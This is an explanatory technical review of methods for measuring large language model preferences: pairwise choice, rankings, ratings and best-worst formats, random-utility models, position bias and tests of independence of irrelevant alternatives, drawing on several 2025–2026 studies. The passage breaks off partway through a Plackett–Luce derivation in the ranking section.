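# Pairwise Choices, Rankings, Ratings and Best–Worst Scaling as Ways to Elicit Language Model Preferences

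## The five formats and what each one asks of a language model

Preference elicitation means working out what someone prefers from their answers to structured questions. Economists, psychologists and market researchers developed it on people, and researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model which of two tasks it would rather do, or which of two states of the world it would rather see, and look for a pattern in the answers. Some of them work on AI safety and worry that a model's choices may follow values nobody intended. Others work on AI welfare and study whether a model could fare well or badly and how to measure that. Developers also use these methods. Anthropic's welfare team gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks to choose between for the Claude 4 system card, the document released with the model.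 The strongest preference the team reported was against harmful tasks, according to *Do LLMs have stable preferences*.

A prompt can ask for a language model's preferences in at least five ways. It can ask the model to choose between two outcomes (pairwise choice), choose one of several (multi-option choice), put a whole list in order (ranking), pick the best and the worst of a small set (best–worst choice), or give a number on a scale (rating). An outcome here is any described state of affairs, task or experience that the model has to evaluate, and a format is the kind of answer the prompt requests.

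### From a sampled answer to a utility

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token that could come next it computes a score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software then usually draws a token at random according to them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. With z for a token's score and T for a setting known as temperature, the probability of token i is

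p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the reply "1" scores one point above the reply "2" and nothing else stands a chance. At temperature 1 the model answers "1" about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero it approaches 100%.

One sampled answer is weak evidence of a preference, because a model that usually answers "1" will sometimes answer "2". Researchers therefore repeat the question and count the answers. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare 144 classroom scenarios in pairs, ten times per pair, and took the share of answers that chose a scenario as the probability that the model prefers it to the other.

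A random-utility model converts such frequencies into utilities. It assumes that each outcome has a fixed utility, that new random noise is added to each utility every time the question is asked, and that the language model picks the outcome with the highest total. The closer two utilities are, the more often the noise reverses their order, so the frequency of reversals measures the distance between them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that softmax sampling fits this description exactly. The logits act as the utilities, the temperature sets the size of the noise, and the noise follows a type I extreme value distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. However, each logit belongs to a reply ("1" or "A") in one particular prompt, so it reflects whatever draws the language model towards the symbol itself as well as towards the outcome.

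The fitted utility summarises a model's behaviour as if the model had preferences, without implying anything about feelings. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) use an operational definition. In their main experiment, a stable preference is a significant correlation between what a model states and what it chooses. They leave open whether models have preferences in a more demanding sense, such as one that requires consciousness. What a model states can also differ from what it does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) separates the two by asking models in the abstract which of two values matters more, and then having them pick an action in a described dilemma where those values conflict.

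### The procedure in *Utility Engineering*

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the study that later work most often copies or argues with, uses pairwise choices. It tests 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, with GPT-4o among the most capable, on 500 one-line outcomes ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt presents two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with only the letter A or B. This is a forced choice, so the prompt allows no tie, abstention or "it depends".

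For each pair, Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten answers with the outcomes in one order and ten with the order reversed, all at temperature 1.0. If kayak wins 17 of the 20, the data point for that pair is 0.85. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of one pair's probability, but each outcome appears in many pairs, and they found that more answers per pair barely changed the utilities. They queried 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, choosing the first ones at random. An algorithm then refitted the utilities in rounds and favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few earlier pairs.

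The fit uses a Thurstonian model, a random-utility model with normally distributed noise. Each outcome has a mean utility and a variance, and the fitting procedure adjusts all 1,000 of these numbers until the predicted frequencies come close to the observed ones. The fitted utilities predicted the winner in pairs left out of the fit 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a simulated respondent that answered at random. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, occurred in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

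Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but the accuracy figure shows only that one ordering accounts for most of a model's answers to one type of question. The same model's ratings could fit a single ordering just as well, but a different one.

They also tested how much the result depends on the prompt. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors and odd capitalisation, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B with colours, numbers or other letters, and placed the question after long stretches of software-engineering text. The utilities from these variants correlated strongly with one another. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference (correlations above 0.99). But every test still asked the model to choose between two options, rather than to rank them,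 rate them or make a best–worst choice.

The closest thing to another format is a set of open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of cases, a respectable rate for free text. The pairwise utilities did not predict the remaining answers, and because an open question supplies no list of options, it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the format.

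A later pairwise study by Autenrieth kept almost the same template but queried every pair. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) also compares every pair, using attributes a model might want to have. It opens a fresh context for each question so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and it reports plain win rates.

### Position bias and counterbalancing

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. If a model tends to pick the first option and the kayak is always listed first, the model will appear to prefer kayaks. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting the same options in different orders so that the effect of position shows up in the data or averages out. Two options have only two possible orders, but four have 24, so researchers often use just four rotations that put each option in every position once. For pairs,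 *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also draws the two labels at random from the alphabet, and runs several wordings of the prompt in both orders. In *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), models chose between their own earlier answer and alternatives, and position shifted the choice rate in every eligible model configuration.

Researchers disagree about what a position effect means. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as indifference. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. On this interpretation, the model always answers "A" when it has no preference, so averaging over both orders correctly records 50–50. They add that averaging improves the fit across many models, but it would also do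 so if answering "A" were just a habit, because averaging would cancel the habit out.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that a model can split 50–50 between two options because it keeps picking the same letter, rather than because it is indifferent. They compare this to a student who ticks the first box on every paper without reading the question. If an examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student will seem to have no preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in its constrained everyday configuration, gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 of their value dilemmas. When they let the model reason first, that share fell to 22% and clear choices appeared. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 61% to 22%. Won and colleagues do not treat the reasoned answers as the model's true values, but they argue that the earlier 50–50 results reflected a preference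 for a letter. They want every study to report how often a model keeps its letter when the options swap.

The car example still holds, because the effect appeared there only near the tipping point. An effect on every item is more serious, though it often leaves the order of outcomes intact. If half of all answers go to a fixed letter, a true preference of 73% shows up as about 62%, which is still above one half, but the apparent gap in utility shrinks by roughly half. If all answers go to that letter, they reveal nothing about the order.

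### Four outcomes, five prompts

Four example tasks can illustrate the formats. A is an hour of conversation on a subject the model chooses, B is fixing a fault in a program, C is copying a list of addresses into a table, and D is replying to a user who does nothing but insult the model. They loosely follow the four rooms of a virtual environment that Tagliabue and Dung built, where a model could move between messages on its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism. Their assumed utilities, chosen for illustration, are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D.

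In the prompts below, a letter in brackets stands for the full description of the task. The options are numbered so that their labels are not confused with the outcomes.

| Format | Prompt | Answer if there were no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Option 1: [A]. Option 2: [B]. Which task would you prefer? Reply with one number. | 1 |
| Multi-option choice | Option 1: [A]. Option 2: [B]. Option 3: [C]. Option 4: [D]. Which task would you prefer? Reply with one number. | 1 |
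| Ranking | The same four options. Order the tasks from most to least preferred. Reply with four numbers. | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Best–worst choice | The same four options. Which task would you prefer most, and which least? Reply with two numbers. | 1, 4 |
| Rating | Task: [A]. How good or bad would this task be for you, from 1 (very bad) through 4 (neither) to 7 (very good)? Reply with one number. Then the same for B, C and D. | For instance 6, 5, 4, 3 |

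A real study would shuffle the options, repeat each prompt, and use a statistical model suited to the kind of answer, because noise affects rankings and ratings differently.

The formats differ first in whether the model sees the outcomes together. A rating prompt of the kind above shows one task and leaves the model to supply its own standard of comparison, while the other four prompts show the alternatives together. This also affects the analysis. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), a study of how to combine ratings and comparisons from people, points out that with ratings alone, a rating of B does not change the estimates for the other items. But if A has beaten B in a comparison, later evidence that B is good raises the estimate for A too. A researcher can also list all four tasks and request four ratings in one reply, which makes the rating format close to a comparison.

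The formats also differ in whether they give ordinal or cardinal information. Ordinal information shows which outcome ranks higher, and cardinal information also shows by how much. A single noiseless ranking of A, B, C and D would look the same if A had a utility of 100 instead of 2. Mazeika and colleagues point out that preferences alone determine a utility function only up to transformations that preserve the order. Repeated noisy choices yield distances only because the researcher assumes a shape for the noise. Ratings look cardinal, but the step from 3 to 4 may not mean as much to the model as the step from 6 to 7. Small changes in wording also matter. Tagliabue and Dung note that asking what a model would "most like" to discuss forces an ordering on the topics, while asking what it would "like" does not.

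Comparisons alone also cannot show whether the insults are bad for the model or merely the least good item on the list. If we add 10 to every utility in the example, so that the tasks stand at 12, 11, 10 and 9, no choice, ranking or best–worst answer changes. A rating scale with a midpoint at least lets the model report whether an item is good or bad, by rating it above or below that point. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues, who had models compare pairs of experiences and then used a separate technique to locate an absolute zero on the utility scale, so that they could call some experiences positive and others negative. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with baselines. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure.

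### The question

Comparing the formats tests for what decision theorists call "procedure invariance", the requirement that the order of the outcomes stay the same when the requested answer changes but the outcomes, the model and the wording do not. In the example, a model that picks A over B in pairs should also rank A above B and give A the higher rating. A researcher cannot hold everything else strictly constant, because a pairwise prompt shows two tasks and a ranking prompt shows four, but the descriptions and the question can stay nearly the same.

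*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compares two studies with different findings. *Utility Engineering* found coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues, using trade-off scenarios, found them in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested. The studies used different outcomes, models and instruments, so a reader cannot tell which difference produced the disagreement. Hung put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models through five instruments, and writes that no earlier group had varied the instrument alone. Two of the instruments fit utilities to pairwise choices, two make a downside more intense until the model changes its choice, and one has the model give an exchange rate. None of the five uses ranking, best–worst choice or rating.

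## Choosing one option from two or from several

Most studies of language model preferences use pairwise choice, and most turn the answers into utilities with one of two formulas. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference between their utilities u(x) and u(y), which gives

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))).

In the running example, an hour of free conversation (A) has a utility of 2, fixing a program (B) has a utility of 1, and the address list (C) has a utility of 0. The log-odds of picking one option over another equal the difference between their utilities, so the language model picks A over B with probability 0.73. It picks B over C with the same probability, because the difference is again 1, and A over C, where the difference is 2, with probability 0.88.

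In the Thurstonian model, with μ for an outcome's mean utility and σ for the standard deviation of its noise,

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noisy utilities. If every outcome has a standard deviation of 1.15, A again beats B 73% of the time. Even for the widest gap in the example, between A and the insulting user (D), the two formulas nearly agree, at 95% for Bradley–Terry and 97% for the Thurstonian model. They come apart when the standard deviations differ, as the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows. An outcome with very noisy utility then stays fairly close to 50–50 against its rivals, even when its mean is well above or below theirs.

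Each of the 28 Thurstonian fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) correctly predicted more than 85% of held-out pairs. A high score means that the utilities predict which of two outcomes a model will choose, but whether they also predict its choice from four depends on the noise.

### From two options to several

Suppose the noise on each utility follows a standard Gumbel distribution, another name for the type I extreme value distribution, and is independent across options. A Gumbel variable falls below a value v with probability exp(−exp(−v)). Option i wins if its noisy total exceeds every other total. If the noise on i happens to be e, option i beats option j whenever the noise on j is below u(i) − u(j) + e. Because the noises are independent, the chance that i beats all its rivals is a product over them:

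Π exp(−exp(−e) · exp(u(j) − u(i))), for every j other than i.

To remove the dependence on e, we average this product over all values of e, weighting each by the Gumbel density exp(−e) · exp(−exp(−e)). The second factor of the density is exactly what the product would contain for j = i, since exp(u(i) − u(i)) is 1. It can therefore join the product. Writing K for the sum of exp(u(j) − u(i)) over all options, i included, we get

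P(i) = ∫ exp(−e) · exp(−K · exp(−e)) de.

The substitution t = exp(−e) turns this into the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(u(i)) gives the multinomial logit:

P(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)).

The multinomial logit formula reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two options. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) credits the formula to two separate lines of work, by R. Duncan Luce, who derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959, and Daniel McFadden, who derived it from random utilities in 1974.

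For the four tasks, the exponentials of the utilities are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. The model therefore picks A with probability 0.64, B with 0.24, C with 0.09 and D with 0.03. A's probability is lower than the 0.73 it had in the pair only because C and D take some probability from both A and B. The odds of A against B are still 2.72 to 1.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. It follows from the formula because the sum in the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another. If IIA holds, a researcher can estimate utilities from pairs and use them to predict choices from longer lists, or estimate them from longer lists and predict choices between pairs.

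People often violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes the best-known counterexample, the red bus/blue bus problem from transport research. A commuter choosing between a car and a red bus gains nothing from a blue bus on the same route, yet the multinomial logit predicts that the blue bus will draw riders from the car. Similarly, if we add a reworded copy of A to the running example, also with a utility of 2, the formula cuts B's predicted share from 27% to 16%, though a model that recognised the copy would have no reason to choose B less often.

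The problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent. Whatever makes conversation more attractive on one occasion should raise the utility of both versions. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), a paper on training language models with ranked choices, lists random-utility models that allow for correlated noise. The nested logit uses correlated extreme-value noise. The probit uses jointly normal noise, and the Thurstonian model above is the special case in which that noise is uncorrelated. Models with correlated noise need more data because they estimate other parameters besides each outcome's utility.

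### When the answer is a single token

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, shows that softmax sampling is an exact random-utility model, a result that rests on the same derivation. A language model that answers with one sampled token therefore makes a multinomial-logit choice whose utilities are its logits divided by the temperature. Economists who study people have to assume a noise distribution and infer the utilities from choices, but with an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download, the sampling rule fixes the noise and researchers can read the logits directly.

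The match is exact only under certain settings. Some software samples only from the most probable tokens, which breaks the formula, so Buchanan and Foster switched this truncation off. The formula also covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens other than the option labels, on which Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability.

Within one prompt, however, the equivalence always holds, because the softmax formula recovers any list of positive probabilities when their logarithms are used as utilities. Even a program that answered every question from a table of random numbers would satisfy it. The result therefore gives an exact way to calculate utilities for one prompt, but no reason to expect the same utilities from the next. A preference for A over B has to hold under a new wording, a new order and a longer list, and only experiments can show whether it does.

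Buchanan and Foster tested this with investment choices. Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation and asked for a letter. One example offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, against 12% with 20%. They tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models, all answering without reasoning first. To summarise the answers they assumed the utility

V = m − β(m² + s²),

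where m is the expected return, s is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, so all twelve were risk averse.

Presenting the same portfolios in a compact table instead of sentences lowered the β of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. A third wording gave 0.0058. The β of Ministral 3 8B went from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while that of the much larger Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The softmax formula fits perfectly under every prompt, but Llama and Ministral do not have a single risk attitude that it could reveal.

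Reasoning before the answer causes a different problem. The final letter still comes from a softmax, but its logits now depend on the reasoning the model has just written, which varies from run to run. The probability of choosing A is therefore an average over possible lines of reasoning, and an average of multinomial logits is usually not a multinomial logit. Suppose the model concludes in half of its runs that conversation (A) is best and in the other half that fixing the program (B) is best, so it chooses A and B equally often. If the reworded copy of A is added, the runs that favor conversation split evenly between the two versions, and the model chooses A 25% of the time, the copy 25% and B 50%. The odds of A against B have fallen from even to 1 to 2, although neither task has changed.

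In a smaller check, Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated risk attitudes changed enough to reorder the models, with Gemma 2 9B replacing Ministral as the most risk averse. Position bias also grew. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of being listed first rose from about 4 points of V to 14, where one point is worth one percentage point of expected return before the penalty for risk. Won and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the tendency of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 to favour a particular letter, so the effect may depend on how well a model reasons. Utilities from one-token answers describe how a model chooses without reasoning first, and they may not apply to a system that does.

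### A third option that both others beat

Buchanan and Foster also tested IIA directly. They took a pair of portfolios and added a third that had a lower return and a higher risk than either. Against the example pair above, a 4% return with a standard deviation of 25% would do. An investor who dislikes risk has no reason to want it, so it should not affect the choice between the other two. For each pair they compared the log-odds of the original two options with and without the third, after correcting for position. If D is the change in log-odds, their index is

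I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)),

which equals 1 when the odds stay put and approaches 0 as the change grows.

Every model was affected. The table gives each model's average index and the factor by which an index of that size would change the odds in a single comparison. The last column gives the scale κ, the number of logit points per unit of V, which is higher for models that answer more decisively.

| Model | IIA index | Equivalent change in odds | Scale κ |
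|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 times | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 5.2 times | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1 times | 0.25 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0 times | 0.39 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 times | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4 times | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 2.1 times | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6 times | 0.16 |
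| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times | 1.04 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 1.4 times | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 0.04 |

The effect of a threefold change in the odds depends on where the odds start. For the seven open-weight models, portfolios that traded higher return against higher risk had average log-odds of 4.2, or a 98.5% chance of picking the favourite. Dividing those odds by three still leaves about 96%. In the running example, where A beats B by 2.72 to 1, the same change would reverse the order by taking A from 73% to 48%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering stays relatively stable while the strength of its preferences does not, and that the instability shows only near indifference. Their index measures the size of the shift and does not count reversals, so it supports the claim about strength better than the claim about ordering.

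Buchanan and Foster link the failures to position bias, since models that treat two identical portfolios differently also tend to score low on IIA. Gemma 2 is an exception, because it splits its choices between identical portfolios fairly evenly but still scores 0.327. Decisiveness probably explains part of the pattern. The three models with the smallest κ are among the four with the best index, and a model whose log-odds are always small cannot shift them much. A training experiment supports this explanation: when Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk attitude but with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. For the Claude and GPT models, they also had to estimate each probability from 50 sampled answers, and sampling error alone pushes the index below 1. The ranking in the table is therefore weak evidence of which models are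 most consistent.

The test is also mild, because both original options beat the added option. Marketing researchers more often study the attraction effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines as a reversal caused by a decoy that only one of the two options dominates. The decoy makes that option look better by comparison. Buchanan and Foster did not include such decoys, or near-copies, for which the independent-noise assumption is weakest.

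Evidence from other kinds of task supports this. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) concerns decision models, which give a probability to each option on a list. It cites a test with 299,463 queries in which every added option changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival, and the change grew with the logarithm of the number of options. Its own experiments used the log-odds from separate pairs to predict probabilities for longer lists. The predictions for the correct answer were off by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. In 22% to 38% of the errors on long lists, the correct answer had won all its pairs. These models are used to pick correct answers rather than express preferences, so the figures may not apply to preferences, but they show how poorly results from pairs can predict results for a longer list.

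Answers to opinion surveys also shift when an option is removed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a model asked how important family is. When "not at all important" is an option, the model assigns 84% probability to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without that option, it assigns 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, even though the removed option had received almost no probability.

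*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports a more reassuring result from a shopping experiment. Language models chose products for a user, mostly from pairs, and the main findings held when the test was repeated on a small set of trios. In the trios, having the highest customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and being the cheapest raised it by 42 to 57 points. Being listed first lowered it by 16 to 37 points. Strong reasons to choose a product evidently still matter when models choose from three options instead of two, which matches what the portfolio data suggest about large gaps in utility.

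### When the model may decline to choose

All the formulas so far assume that the model picks one of the options, and under forced choice even a model with no view has to express one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues compared forced choice with a version that also allowed the replies "equal" and "it depends". They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, using abstract questions about pairs of values and descriptions of 3,000 dilemmas.

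The models often gave neutral replies when they were allowed to. On the abstract questions, between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. For most models, then, at least half of the preferences recorded under forced choice were ones the model would not otherwise have stated.

Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from the abstract questions and once from the dilemmas, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They excluded neutral answers from both. With forced choices in both the questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. When they allowed neutral replies, but only to the abstract questions, the correlation rose for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. They attribute the increase to neutral replies removing comparisons on which the model has no firm view. Among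 the 16 models for which they had a capability score, the more capable ones also had higher correlations when neutral replies were allowed, but not when all choices were forced.

Allowing neutral replies on both sides lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. This is mostly because the ranking from the dilemmas counts wins and losses, and a neutral reply yields neither. A model that stays neutral in 95% of dilemmas leaves 150 of the 3,000 to rank 16 values, and those 150 are not a random sample, because they are the cases where one action seemed clearly better. Some versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in nearly every dilemma. A correlation near zero in this condition mainly reflects how little data remained, so it is weak evidence that a model's stated values conflict with its choices.

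The higher figure of 0.7 calls for the same caution because it measures agreement only on questions where a model chose an option. The study used a temperature of zero, so each question produced a single reply, and a neutral reply removed the question from the analysis. If the study had sampled several replies per question, a researcher could have set aside the neutral ones and studied the odds between A and B.

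Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the statistical model instead of discarding them. This is straightforward for "equal". The researcher could assume that the language model gives this answer whenever the two noisy utilities fall within some distance of each other, and estimate that distance along with the utilities. "It depends" is harder to handle. A language model may place a high value on both privacy and safety, while its choice between them depends on the situation. Treating "it depends" as a sign of a small gap in utility would misdescribe such a case.

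A smaller experiment compared free-form and forced answers from GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the same pairs of options. Ten of the twelve options were tasks from the Claude 4 system card, the five that Claude Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In the free-form condition, the model replied in its own words, up to 1,000 tokens, and a second language model identified which option it had picked, if any. In the forced condition, the software accepted only one of the two options as an answer. The experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers and set the utility of "Do nothing" to zero, so a positive utility meant the model preferred the task to doing nothing.

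The sign of each task's utility was the same across both conditions and both models, but the sizes differed, for some tasks by more than sampling error could explain. When they could answer freely, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added that the question looked like a test. These refusals left little data on how the harmful tasks compared with one another, whereas the forced condition produced a ranking of them. The agreement on signs is unsurprising, because the tasks ranged from poems and water filters to a lethal virus and sabotaged nuclear plants, and any method should separate those. The experimenter suggests that the free-form condition may have changed the sizes by giving the models room to reason, but it also let them refuse, and this design cannot separate the two effects.

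### One ordering or several

Even if a model always chooses and the researcher averages out the effects of position and wording, fitting utilities still means assuming that all the answers come from one ordering with random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young dispute this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four comparison tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. These are judgements of quality, morality and fact, so they bear only indirectly on what a model wants for itself, but the statistical question is the same.

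Their test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x should beat z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The idea is that x is further from z than from y, and a wider gap should produce a clearer win. For every triple of items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the observed frequencies fell short of this requirement and averaged the shortfalls. To see how large the average would be by chance, they fitted a smooth relation between the items' overall win rates and the pairwise frequencies, without assuming a normal or Gumbel shape. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the fitted relation.

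The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. Position bias or a change of wording could produce this excess, so the test was repeated within each fixed combination of wording and order. The excess remained in every one. It was only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and was largest, at about 0.09, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

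Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can account for the answers under any independent and identically distributed noise. The condition that the noise be identically distributed is important. At one point they write that all random-utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true when every outcome has the same noise, because the probability of a win then depends only on the gap in utility, but it is false when the amount of noise differs between outcomes.

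Take three outcomes x, y and z with mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Let x and y have standard deviations of 0.1 and z a standard deviation of 5. The Thurstonian formula gives these results:

- x beats y with probability Φ(1 / √0.02), which is almost exactly 1.
- y beats z with probability Φ(1 / √25.01), or 0.58.
- x beats z with probability Φ(2 / √25.01), or 0.66.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least as high as the first. It is 0.34 lower, even though all three figures come from a single order of mean utilities. This happens because the noise in z's utility is large compared with the gaps between its mean and the other two means. A model might behave this way towards an outcome that it understands poorly, or whose description can be read in several ways. The Thurstonian models that Mazeika and colleagues fit give each outcome its own variance, so they can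 accommodate such shortfalls, and a violation of strong stochastic transitivity does not rule them out.

The same three outcomes can be ranked differently in the two formats. Pairwise choices give the order x, y, z. When the model chooses from all three at once, x wins about 66% of the time, z wins about 34%, and y almost never wins, so the order by share of choices is x, z, y. Outcome z wins whenever noise raises its utility above 2, while y almost always loses to x because x has a slightly higher utility and neither has much noise. The model, the utilities and the noise are the same in both formats, but a researcher who compares raw choice shares across them could mistake the difference for a change of preference.

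Unequal variances cannot explain cycles among majority choices, however. Under the Thurstonian formula, the outcome with the higher mean is always more likely to be chosen from a pair, so only sampling error can produce such cycles. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Fifty items form 19,600 triples, so one cycle could be chance. Cycles more common than sampling error allows would count against unequal variances as well.

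Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a language model holds several orderings and draws on different ones for different answers. They fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own utilities and share of answers chosen at random. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. In most cases, the mixture predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. Several orderings also appeared on questions of fact, which have only one right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which suggests patchy knowledge more than competing values. Chawla and colleagues also compared the mixture only with single-ordering models that assume equal noise. A Thurstonian model with separate variances might have closed some of the gap,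 and they acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture.

The possibility of a mixture also affects multi-option studies. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a multinomial logit to a language model's choices. It does not use a mixed logit, which lets utilities vary, because it studies one decision-maker rather than a population. If a single language model can switch between orderings, that reason no longer holds, and IIA may fail as it did with varying lines of reasoning.

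A more general test also allows for unequal variances. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two described acts was morally worse. Each set contained seven acts, one for each of seven moral principles, which gave 21 pairs. Each model judged six sets in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of results per model and 60 in total. The researchers read the probabilities of the first token instead of sampling answers. They then tested whether any random-utility model could produce the 21 probabilities in a set, with noise of any shape, variance or correlation between acts. Such a model exists if some weighted mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven acts reproduces those probabilities, and only then.

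Any random-utility model implies that P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) never exceeds 1. The three-outcome example meets this condition, since 1 + 0.58 − 0.66 = 0.92. Only 13 of the 60 sets of language model answers met all the conditions for a random-utility model, and none of the 13 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 4. In 36 sets, the answers met a looser criterion, that majority choices form a consistent ranking. So a single ranking often describes which act a model chooses more often, even when the exact probabilities fit neither one noisy ranking nor a mixture of several.

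This is stronger evidence against random-utility models than the results on strong stochastic transitivity, but position bias complicates it. Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, so any bias towards the first or second act remains in the probabilities. In 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed whether a ranking existed. Wasson and colleagues did not test the average of the two orders for each set, which would have shown how many failures position alone explains.

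When all twelve sets were averaged for each model, four of the five models passed the general test, including Gemini, which had failed on every set individually. If every set passes, the average must pass too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings, but averaging can hide failures. Most pairwise studies average over orders and wordings before fitting a model, so part of the coherence in the good fits they report may come from averaging.

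## Ranking a whole list

The four tasks in the running example (conversation, fixing a program, copying addresses and the insulting user) have 24 possible orders. A language model whose answers are noisy will produce several of them, so the researcher needs a formula that turns utilities into a probability for each order.

### Ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as repeated multinomial-logit choices from the options that remain. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces it to Luce's axiom about choice and to a 1975 paper by the statistician Robin Plackett, who derived the same formula. The exponentials of the four utilities are still 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and the order A, B, C, D takes three choices:

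1. A from all four tasks, with probability 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.64.
2. B from B, C and D, with probability 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.67.
3. C from C and D, with probability 1 / 1.37 = 0.73.

D then takes the last place automatically. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.31. In general, for an order x(1), x(2), …, x(n),

P = Π exp(u(x(j))) / (exp(u(x(j))) + … + exp(u(x(n)))),

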